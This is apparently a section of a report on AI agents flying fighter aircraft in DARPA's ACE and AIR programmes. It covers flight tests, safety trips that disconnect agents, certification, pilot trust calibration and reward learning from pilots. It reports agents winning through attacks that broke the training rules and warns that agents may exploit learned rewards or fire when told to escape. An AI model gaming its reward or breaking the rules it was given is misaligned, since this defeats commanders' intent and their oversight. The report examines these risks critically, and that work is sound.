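By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next step was combat beyond visual range, which AIR, the successor to ACE, is meant to address. DARPA (2026) plans to test several AI agents in flight on its converted F-16s, then move on to larger groups of aircraft.

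Longer range makes reward design harder because results take longer to arrive. If a missile takes a minute to reach its target and the agent makes ten decisions a second, then at launch a hit would be worth about 0.2 per cent of its full value under Lockheed's discount factor of 0.99. Designers could discount less steeply, have the agent make fewer decisions, or reward a good shot before anyone knows whether it hit.

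The Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). Up to six designs could go forward in the round after the June 2026 contracts (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

Buying the autonomy software separately from the aircraft lets the Air Force replace one without the other. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a prototype of Anduril's YFQ-44A switched in mid-flight between the company's own Lattice software and Shield AI's Hivemind, and completed test tasks with both. But two companies could interpret the same order differently. If one company's software treats "defend this area" as permission to pursue and the other's does not, a leader needs to know which company's software is flying the aircraft.

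#### What the flights demonstrated

Recent tests have involved more teamwork than the 2020 trials did. Shield AI (2026) announced that Hivemind flew two real US Navy target drones together in December 2025. The drones worked with a virtual F-18 to defend patrol positions against simulated adversaries trying to get past them or attack friendly forces, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026). In a task like this, a kill is useful only if it helps to protect the position.

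*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reported that two of Anduril's production FQ-44A aircraft flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range on 26 October 2026 and carried out coordinated air combat manoeuvres. Hivemind flew both aircraft. The flight became public on 9 November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described it as the first formation flight by several of these aircraft and reported that they used tactics for air combat beyond visual range.

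The formation flight is evidence that the software can coordinate two uncrewed aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the software can support a crewed leader, which is a different task. An F-22 pilot had directed a single FQ-44A a few weeks earlier (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*).

#### How a pilot gives orders

In that earlier test, the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving one aircraft "high-level tactical directives" that its software carried out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Crewed fighters had flown alongside the drones during the summer but had not controlled them. At first, the Air Force will pair its collaborative combat aircraft only with the F-22.

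Tests with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, give a better idea of what such orders might be. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes an F-22 pilot using a data link to order the drone to fly to waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. The drone's software translated each order into manoeuvres, so the pilot did not steer it with a joystick.

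Weapons have additional controls. Before the July 2026 missile test, the Air Force used simulated firings to check that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to its article *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans would still oversee weapon release.

These public accounts don't make clear whether Hivemind relied on learned policies or scripted behaviours. Shield AI calls it "AI-enabled", which could describe either one or a mixture. Conventional software can hold formation or fly between waypoints, so those tasks don't require a learned policy, and coordinated combat manoeuvres could be either learned or scripted.

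The difference matters to a commander. If a scripted behaviour makes the aircraft turn back at a boundary, engineers can find the line responsible and change it, but to change the same behaviour in a learned policy, they have to change the reward, retrain the agent and test it again. AIR's agents could bring more learned policies to these aircraft.

### Changing the mission in flight

A leader can't retrain an AI wingman halfway through a mission, but designers can prepare it in several ways for a change in what the leader wants.

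| Method | What the leader changes | What designers must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as an input | A setting that the policy observes | One policy, trained with many settings |
| Menu of behaviours | The current task | A tested behaviour for each item |
| Choice among trained policies | Which policy is flying | Several policies and safe ways to switch |

**Goal as an input.** In the leader and wingman example, the mission input could be a number that sets how much the leader's loss counts. The wingman should chase if the number is below 0.5, stay if it is between 0.5 and about 4.4, and draw fire if it is higher. One policy would then cover three different missions.

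Few pilots would want to choose between settings of 4 and 5 mid-fight, when that small change could mean losing the wingman. Designers could offer labelled settings such as "hunt", "escort" and "protect me at any cost", and keep each well away from the values where the agent's behaviour changes. They would also have to test whether the agent follows the setting. If the setting made no difference in most training fights, the agent may have learned to ignore it.

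Selmonaj and colleagues used a simple version of this method to choose targets. When the commander picks a different opponent, the fight policy receives that opponent's position and attacks without retraining. A human leader could pick the target in the same way.

**A menu of behaviours.** The orders in the MQ-20 test are easy for a pilot to understand, and engineers can test each one separately. But the menu leaves out much of the commander's intent. For example, an aircraft told to patrol might meet an enemy just outside its area, and somebody has to decide in advance whether it should pursue. The pilot could set some of these details, such as a maximum pursuit distance, but having too many to set would leave little time to fly.

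A pilot could replace the commander policy and choose whether each aircraft follows its trained policy for fighting or the one for escaping. This would remove the need for a commander's reward, because the pilot already knows what the mission requires. Each policy would still behave as its own reward trained it to.

The main difficulty is speed. Lockheed's selector could change policies ten times a second, and the commander policy could do so about once a second for every aircraft. A pilot who is also flying a fighter can't keep up, so each policy would have to work well for much longer without a switch. Designers would need to train the policies with longer gaps between switches, and to start some training fights in the awkward positions that a late or sudden switch might leave.

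The policy names could also mislead. An agent using the escape policy earns no reward for a kill, but it can still fire. A leader who selected "escape" to call off an attack might see the wingman shoot while leaving. Blocking the weapons in software would prevent this much more reliably.

With all these methods, the leader needs a working link to change anything in flight. If the link fails, the wingman could continue with its last order, return to formation or go home. The right choice depends on the mission, so the leader should set it before take-off. A wingman escorting a tanker might stay with it, while one on its way to attack might have to turn back.

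## What the flight tests showed

A wingman that loses its link to the leader has to rely on its training, and ACE's agents trained in simulators. Since December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force have flown such agents in real F-16s to find out how well that training carries over. Their published results are mostly about safety. They include some evidence that the agents followed the training rules, but very little about how well the agents fought.

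### The first flights, against simulated opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI-controlled flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared them with one of the laboratory's own programmes, whose agents fought beyond visual range. ACE's agents flew dogfights against computer-generated aircraft controlled by other AI agents. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied agents, according to DARPA. ACE had planned to test its agents on smaller aircraft first. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed the programme, said that using the X-62A let the team skip that stage and save at least a year.

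Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not describe. The agents stayed within the boundaries of the real airspace. But a simulated opponent poses no risk of collision, so these flights could not show whether an agent would keep a safe distance from another aircraft.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives one example of a problem that appeared in flight. During early tests, pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the opponent, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

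Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021, but has not said whether this agent was developed from Falco. Before flying an agent live, the company expected it to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the attack and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured smooth control, efficient use of g and accurate gunnery. It does not list closing speed, so an agent could apparently have passed while approaching in a way that pilots disliked.

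A rule like the pilots' could affect much more than the final approach. Suppose, for illustration, that it allowed 50 feet per second of closing speed for every 1,000 feet of distance. An agent chasing an opponent at that limit would take 22 seconds to close from 3,000 feet to 1,000. The same rule would forbid head-on passes, because two fighters flying at each other close at well over 1,000 feet per second. Shield AI has not said whether its rule applied from every angle, or whether the agent lost reward for breaking it.

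### The fights against a crewed F-16

Over two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the fights the following April in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Aerospace America reported that EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI supplied the agents, and that the Applied Physics Laboratory provided another as a benchmark.

The testers increased the difficulty in stages. The agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. In some fights the X-62A started at a disadvantage. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, wrote that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles per hour, although Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights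 with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) took it to be the speed of the aircraft.

ACE made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers often made changes overnight, and could load them while the X-62A was waiting to take off or already in the air. The crew could also switch between versions of an agent between fights.

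This speed let the team respond quickly to pilots' complaints, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret, because the 21 flights tested many versions of several companies' agents. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without breaking a rule, that would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it breaks rules on at most about 13 per cent of flights. Each flight included several fights, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but DARPA has not published the number of fights.

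### How the X-62A disconnects an agent

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that is separate from the agent. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022.

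Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of ACE's safety pilots, told The Air Current that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly get better. He said the trips protect the aircraft so well that every test flight counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the trips guard against collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and against exceeding the airframe's limits.

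The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, but Kohler reports that they never needed to during the dogfights. This may mean there were no automatic trips either, since a trip hands control to the safety pilot, but officials have not published a count.

This protection let the team fly an agent before knowing whether its reward was right. It also means a safe flight is only limited evidence about the reward, because the system should have stopped any dangerous action, whatever the agent had learned.

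### No violations of the training rules

In DARPA's 2024 video about the tests, a speaker whom The War Zone could not identify says "there were no violations of the training rules". This is the most important public claim about the agents' behaviour, because Falco won in 2020 with attacks that those rules forbid. But the X-62A could have stayed within the rules for at least four reasons, and only one would show that the agents had learned them.

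The agents may have learned the rules in training. Defense News reports that the agents used in the 2020 simulations had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that prevent a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Hefron said the team added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School, said the agents flew only after simulations had shown them to be routinely safe. Shield AI also included its limit on closing speed in training. Training therefore probably helped the agents follow the rules, but none of these accounts mentions an agent losing reward for coming within 500 feet or for a head-on gun attack.

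Separate software may have enforced the rules. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* says the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and had fail-safes in place. This could mean a filter on the agent's commands, the safety trips, or both.

The design of the tests may have kept the aircraft apart. According to Shield AI, a fight had to stop if it reached 10,000 feet of altitude or 1,000 feet of separation. The separation limit is twice the 500-foot minimum in the training rules. When one aircraft is chasing another and closing at 50 miles per hour, it takes nearly seven seconds to go from 1,000 feet to 500, which leaves time to call off the fight. In a nose-to-nose pass at 1,200 miles per hour, it takes less than three-tenths of a second. The extra margin would have helped to prevent violations in a chase, but in a head-on pass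 the aircraft would have needed to turn aside much earlier.

Finally, the human pilot in the F-16 may have kept the two aircraft apart. Either aircraft can prevent a close pass by turning away, and the human knew the rules and had good reason to follow them. An agent that had learned nothing about the 500-foot bubble could still have no violations against that pilot.

Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority, which sounds weaker than DARPA's claim that there were none. The two are compatible if Shield AI counted breaches of the stricter test limits. An agent that came as close as 800 feet to the other aircraft would have broken the 1,000-foot test limit but not the training rules.

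The technical papers published so far do not show which explanation is right. Pope and colleagues give the rewards for Lockheed's 2020 agent, but no developer has published the rewards for the agents that flew in 2023. Singletary and colleagues flew their safety filter on the X-62A a year after the dogfights, with a human at the controls. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that an ACE team trained a new kind of neural network for live flight within six months, but the paper is mainly about a simulator for future research.

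DARPA could answer much of this without revealing who won. It could publish how often the safety trips disconnected each agent, and how often the same agents broke the training rules in simulation with the other safeguards switched off. If they rarely broke the rules there, even against opponents that ignored them, training is probably the main reason they followed the rules in flight.

### Separation and gun angle compared with 2020

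| | 2020 final against Banger | September 2023 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Both aircraft routinely broke the 500-foot limit | As close as 2,000 feet in nose-to-nose passes |
| Gun attacks from in front | Routine, and the main way Falco won | No breach of the rules, according to DARPA's video |
| Lowest permitted altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI |
| People at risk | None | The crews of both aircraft |
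| Result | 5–0 to the agent | Not published |

A pass that stays 2,000 feet away is a very different manoeuvre from Falco's attack. In this report's own calculation, two aircraft fly straight at each other at 600 miles per hour each, then turn away in opposite directions at 9 g. To come no closer than 2,000 feet, they must start turning when they are about 5,000 feet apart. The gun in the trials did no damage beyond 3,000 feet, so neither aircraft would have scored. If they had kept aiming at each other until they were 3,000 feet apart, they would have passed about 800 feet apart even with perfectly timed turns.

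An agent that fought like Falco therefore could not have used its usual attack in passes like these. If the 2023 agents won any fights, they probably needed other tactics, such as getting behind the opponent. This would be closer to what the doctrine recommends, but it may have resulted from the distances the testers allowed rather than from a preference for the control zone.

The 135-degree rule is harder to check than the distance. It limits gun attacks but does not forbid flying past the opponent nose to nose. Nobody fires real bullets in a practice fight, so the testers had to decide what counted as an attack. DARPA has not said whether they counted every moment when the agent pointed at the F-16 from in front or only those when it tried to fire. An agent could break the rule many times under the first definition and never under the second.

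### Why officials named no winner

Hefron gave reporters two reasons for not saying who won. He said the question missed the point, because the tests were meant to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* reported that he also cited "national security reasons". Both are reasonable, because an adversary would learn something about the agents' ability from a win rate, and the rate would be hard to interpret when agents, starting positions and software kept changing.

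Valpiani told reporters that trust, for ACE, means achieving the objectives of a practice fight while complying with established norms. He added that the agents had sometimes behaved in ways the team did not expect. Because of secrecy, the public has heard about compliance but cannot judge whether the agents achieved their objectives. Compliance alone does not show that they did, because an agent can keep every safety rule by fighting timidly.

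Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. He did not say how many of those were real flights or who the opponents were, so a commander can learn little from the figure about the fights with the crewed F-16.

The flights continued in 2024, and in May the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it against a crewed F-16.

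### Unexpected turns in 2025

Later flights included a clearer example of an agent surprising its crew. In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew agents that they and Lockheed Martin had trained to evade simulated missiles. The project, called Have Remy, began with dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which was about half a dozen live flights, according to Aerospace America.

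The agents mostly rolled, pulled or weaved as the pilots expected. But to turn left, one agent banked right and then pushed the nose away, which made the crew float out of their seats. James Wang, a flight test engineer who was aboard one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating".

This turn may have been a good way to avoid a missile. An uncrewed aircraft could use it without making anyone ill, although it might still surprise a leader flying nearby. For an aircraft with people aboard, a designer would probably want to penalise such turns, at least when a more ordinary turn would work as well.

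The crew took control once the agent had escaped the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Exceeding a limit was therefore a planned way for a test to end, but Aerospace America does not report how often this happened. The project's participants said their main aim was to find out whether agents trained in this way would behave in flight as they had in simulation, and they reported that the agents did. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reported that the students also helped to assess software that checks this automatically. Such software could warn a crew that an agent was behaving differently than it had in simulation, but not that the simulated behaviour was itself undesirable.

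### Finding the opponent with a real sensor

Falco always had its opponent's exact position. In the X-62A's earlier dogfights, human operators locked on to the target while the agent flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In April 2026, the agent locked on by itself, using an infrared sensor carried in a pod, and made 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin revealed the tests in August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

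This is a substantial step beyond the 2020 trials. An infrared sensor measures the direction of a heat source, but the distance has to be calculated or obtained another way. The agent also had to cope with errors and gaps in the real sensor's data.

The intercepts were easier than a dogfight in other ways. An agent can reach a target despite errors that would make a gunshot miss. In the trials, guns had to be aimed to within 1 degree. The published accounts don't include how many attempts failed, how close the aircraft came or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The tests show that an agent can intercept an aircraft with imperfect information, but not that it could win a head-on exchange of fire under the same conditions.

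More realistic tests may follow. The Air Force expects to finish fitting a new radar to the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate flights early in 2027.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel project in April 2026 tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its user. This could be very useful to a commander, who could change a limit without retraining the agent. The test also suggests that the Air Force does not intend to rely on the reward alone to keep agents within limits.

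### An ordinary F-16 at Eglin

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, so success in it did not show that an agent could fly a normal fighter. In June 2026, pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began check flights in F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. An AI agent took control in flight about a month later, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

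The kit connects to the controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. DARPA's July 2026 announcement covers the equipment rather than how well the agent flies, so it adds little evidence about rewards. Valpiani said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war.

### Certifying an agent that learned to fly

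In DARPA's 2024 video, Valpiani said there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems. The X-62A's designers got around this for testing by relying on the safety trips and the pilots, so nobody had to prove that the agent itself was safe.

By December 2026 the civil route was closer, but not for agents like these. The main effort is a joint standard from SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which both write technical standards for aviation. In August 2025 they hoped to publish it by June 2026. The responsible group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

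The first edition will exclude dogfighting agents for two reasons. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, it covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning is left to the second edition, and EUROCAE plans to publish a study by June 2027 of what that would require. The first edition also stops at assurance level C, while the highest level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Software with full control of a fighter would normally need a level above C.

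European regulators are at a similar stage. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the first proposed rules leave reinforcement learning for later. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has drafted guidance that includes it, but in September the agency still described that guidance as proposed (EASA, 2026).

The US Air Force approves its own aircraft and does not have to wait for civil standards, but its AI-controlled F-16s still carried pilots in 2026. Uncrewed wingmen will have nobody aboard to take over, so the Air Force will need stronger evidence about the agent or about the software that restrains it.

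Reward design is one reason that evidence is hard to produce. Engineers can normally trace each piece of flight software back to a written requirement, and the presentation on the draft standard identifies the loss of this link as a basic problem with machine learning. In reinforcement learning, the nearest substitute for a written requirement is the reward. An inspector could see from the reward that the agent loses 10 points for coming within 500 feet, but would still have to test the trained policy to find out whether it stays outside that distance.

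## Asking pilots: trust measurements and rewards learned from their judgements

Engineers can test a policy against a written limit such as 500 feet, but much of what a leader wants from a wingman is hard to write down. Pilots who ride with an agent or watch its fights can still often recognise good and bad behaviour. Researchers can therefore measure how far pilots trust an agent, and use pilots' flying and opinions to build the reward more systematically than Pope and colleagues did when they asked pilots for advice.

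### How ACE measured trust

DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* lists four aims for pilots' trust in combat autonomy: to measure, calibrate, increase and predict it. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibration sometimes means reducing a pilot's trust.

To measure trust, ACE had Air Force test pilots manage a wider battle from the cockpit while an AI agent handled a dogfight. They flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. *Automating Flight Control* reports that a safety pilot carried out the agent's commands. Sensors recorded the test pilots' physiological responses and where they looked. A pilot who trusts the agent should concentrate on the wider battle instead of repeatedly checking the dogfight.

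In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which nine pilots took part in nine short combat scenarios in live flight. The researchers used three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disconnected the agent, how much the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working mentally. They concluded that these can be measured during a dogfight, and used conventional trust questionnaires to validate them. They did not assess whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount, leaving that for later work.

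Questionnaires may be a poor standard for this purpose. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported a study in which 17 military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once with automation available. Their stated trust in the automation was not enough to predict how much they used it. The tasks were much simpler than a dogfight, but the result is a reason to give pilots' behaviour more weight than their questionnaire answers.

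A pilot's behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. A pilot might stop watching the agent because the battle task has become difficult, or watch it closely because a hard turn is coming. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to find which phases of a fight raise a pilot's workload, since researchers could otherwise easily mistake a busy pilot for a trusting one.

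In late January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School hosted an ACE "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA has published no results from either, so it isn't publicly known whether pilots' trust matched the ability of the agents that fought the crewed F-16.

### Why a trusted agent may still have the wrong reward

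Suppose pilots ride with an agent through a hundred one-against-one fights, and it wins smoothly while keeping a safe distance. They would have good reason to trust it in that kind of fight. But if its reward did not account for the loss of its leader, it might still leave its leader to chase an enemy, and the pilots could not have learned this from one-against-one fights.

Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that after flying in the X-62A in May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. But the flight did not test a large part of that decision. The agent was pursuing a crewed jet that everyone knew was taking part in the exercise, so it never had to work out whether an aircraft was hostile.

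Pilots can also distrust an agent that is doing the right thing. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied test pilots' trust in software that pulls a fighter away from the ground. The pilots' trust depended partly on the software avoiding needless interventions, and partly on its escape manoeuvres matching the way pilots prefer to fly. They would presumably have trusted an equally safe but unfamiliar escape less. The missile-evading agent with the nauseating left turn may have had this problem.

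Pilots don't always reject unfamiliar tactics, though. Banger lost to Falco's head-on attack and still said he would like to have it on his own side in some circumstances.

### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Trust is calibrated when a pilot relies on an agent about as much as its performance deserves. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, slides on work by SoarTech, one of the eight companies in the 2020 trials, gives a definition based on three probabilities:

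- a is the agent's actual chance of doing a task successfully.
- h is the pilot's chance of doing the same task by hand.
- t is the pilot's estimate of a.

A pilot trusts the agent too much when t > h > a, and too little when t < h < a. Suppose a pilot could escape from an attacker 60 per cent of the time (h) and believes the agent would escape 80 per cent of the time (t). If the agent would really escape only 40 per cent of the time (a), leaving it in control lowers the chance of escape by 20 percentage points. If the agent would escape 70 per cent of the time, the pilot still overestimates it but is right to leave it in control.

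A leader can't take over the controls of an uncrewed wingman, so the comparison has to be with something else the leader could do, such as making the attack themselves or calling the wingman back.

The value of *a* also depends on what counts as success. Falco won all five fights against Banger, so its record is perfect if success means a kill, but much worse if the kill must also respect the training rules. A pilot's trust could therefore be well calibrated to an agent's ability to win but badly calibrated to whether it does what a commander wants.

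Researchers could measure calibration by defining success in advance and asking pilots before each simulated fight how likely the agent is to succeed. If their trust is well calibrated, the agent should succeed in about 80 per cent of the fights they rate at 80 per cent. Twenty fights are too few to check this, because an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would typically succeed in about 62 to 98 per cent of them. With 100 fights, the range narrows to about 72 to 88 per cent. Researchers would need separate figures for attacking, neutral and defensive starts, since an agent may be good at one and poor at another.

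Simulators are the only affordable place to run this many fights. Kendall has argued that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and drone wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). But if the simulator has the same flaws as the one used in training, pilots will learn to trust an agent that is less reliable in the air than in the simulator.

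For real flight, ACE looked to the developers of self-driving cars, who count the miles driven per disengagement, an occasion when a person takes over. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) proposed flight hours per disengagement as the equivalent. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human, and argued that the Air Force would have to use whole squadrons as test aircraft to collect enough hours.

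Hours per disengagement depends on the pilot as well as the agent. An inattentive pilot may never disconnect a dangerous agent, and a nervous pilot may keep disconnecting a good agent. To tell these cases apart, researchers could simulate the rest of each fight from the moment of disengagement to see what the agent would have done. They should also replay fights in which the pilot did not disconnect the agent.

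#### Helping pilots adjust their trust

SoarTech tried to correct pilots' trust during the fight by adding three features to a head-mounted virtual reality display. The first showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. The second showed its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the third warned of upcoming hard turns. Taylor reports that pilots found the first useful, although some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The warning of hard turns was not fully working when pilots evaluated it.

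The chance of winning was difficult to compute and would be useful only if it were reliable. Many learned agents already estimate their future reward, but this differs from their chance of winning and omits anything the reward omits. An agent with no penalty for near-collisions could give a high estimate just before one. Taylor suggests combining the agent's own assessment with one from separate software.

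In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which was partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that guides pilots' attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while the researchers simulated an agent being in control. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The better task performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the autonomy too little without the system. The study can't settle this because there was no real agent whose reliability could be compared with the pilots' trust.

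Leaders may also have to judge several wingmen at once. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which each of 13 fighter pilots monitored four drones at a time for errors, and made 24 observations of drones in total. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. This is sensible if the drones run different software, but if they all run the same policy, the others could make the same mistake.

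### Inferring a reward from how pilots fly

Trust measurements can warn designers that something is wrong without telling them how to change the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning offers a more direct way to use pilots' knowledge. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. The inverse method starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out. One common version works like this:

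1. Researchers record pilots flying many fights.
2. They choose features that might matter to a pilot, such as adverse angle, closing speed, height and distance.
3. They give each feature a weight, and add up the weighted features to get a trial reward.
4. They train an agent on this reward and compare its fights with the pilots'.
5. They change the weights so that the pilots' flying earns more than the agent's, then repeat the last two steps until the two are similar.

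For example, if the pilots mostly flew behind the opponent and the agent mostly flew in front, the next trial reward would give more weight to being behind.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recordings, then used the resulting reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Demonstrating the manoeuvres was easier for the expert than writing down the right balance of the 24 features.

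The main weakness is that many rewards can explain the same flying. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any recording. Potential-based shaping terms don't change the best policy either, so no one could tell from recordings of perfect flying whether the pilot's "true" reward included them.

In a dogfight, the method can therefore copy a pilot's habit without finding the reason for it. A pilot who never passes within 500 feet of an opponent may be obeying the training rules, avoiding a collision or staying clear of wreckage. An agent that inferred the wrong reason could behave badly when the rules changed. It might also learn to avoid long 9 g turns, which exhaust pilots, even though its own aircraft would have nobody aboard.

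Few published air combat studies seem to use the method. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) cites one that used it to generate manoeuvres for uncrewed aircraft with imperfect observations. The 2024 framework combines imitation of an expert with a hand-written reward of five terms, so its designers still had to decide what to reward.

### Fitting a reward to pilots' choices

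In preference learning, a pilot doesn't fly but watches recordings of two fights and chooses the better one. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) cites research that found people make such comparisons more easily and consistently than they give scores. A pilot can also prefer a manoeuvre that no human could fly.

The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. If G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards for fights A and B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

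P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

The probability is one half when the two fights have equal rewards, and it rises towards 1 as A's advantage grows. The larger β is, the more often judges mistakenly choose the fight with the lower reward.

Suppose 100 pilots compare a kill from behind with a head-on kill, and 80 prefer the one from behind. With β set to 1, the difference in reward that best fits their choices is

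G(rear) − G(head-on) = ln(80 / 20) ≈ 1.39

Only the difference matters, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

A third fight, in which the agent breaks off safely without a kill, can test the model. If 60 of the 100 pilots prefer breaking off to the head-on kill, breaking off is worth ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.41 more than that kill. The rear attack should then be worth 0.98 more than breaking off, and about 73 per cent of pilots should prefer it. If only half do, the choices do not fit a single scale, perhaps because the pilots have different missions in mind.

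These totals cover whole fights, but an agent needs a reward at each moment. The full method therefore has a few more steps:

1. An agent flies a varied set of simulated fights.
2. Pilots compare pairs of them.
3. Software fits a reward for each moment, so that the totals over whole fights predict the pilots' choices.
4. The agent trains on this reward and produces new fights.
5. Pilots compare the new fights, and the software fits the reward again.

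The last step matters because an agent may find ways to earn the learned reward that pilots have never seen and would reject.

#### Tests on simulated jets and real drones

Bewley and colleagues applied this method to a simulated fast jet with three tasks: joining and following another jet's path, chasing a jet that moved erratically, and landing. None involved shooting. The first task is the closest to a wingman's duties because it is a very simple kind of formation flying. An earlier paper, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), lists accompanying a friendly aircraft in formation among the tasks the simulator could support.

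Their learned reward was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules based on 30 features such as distance, roll and height. A person can read it and see, for example, how much reward the agent loses by flying too low. Neural networks are the usual choice for a learned reward but are very hard to read. In these tasks, the trees performed competitively with them.

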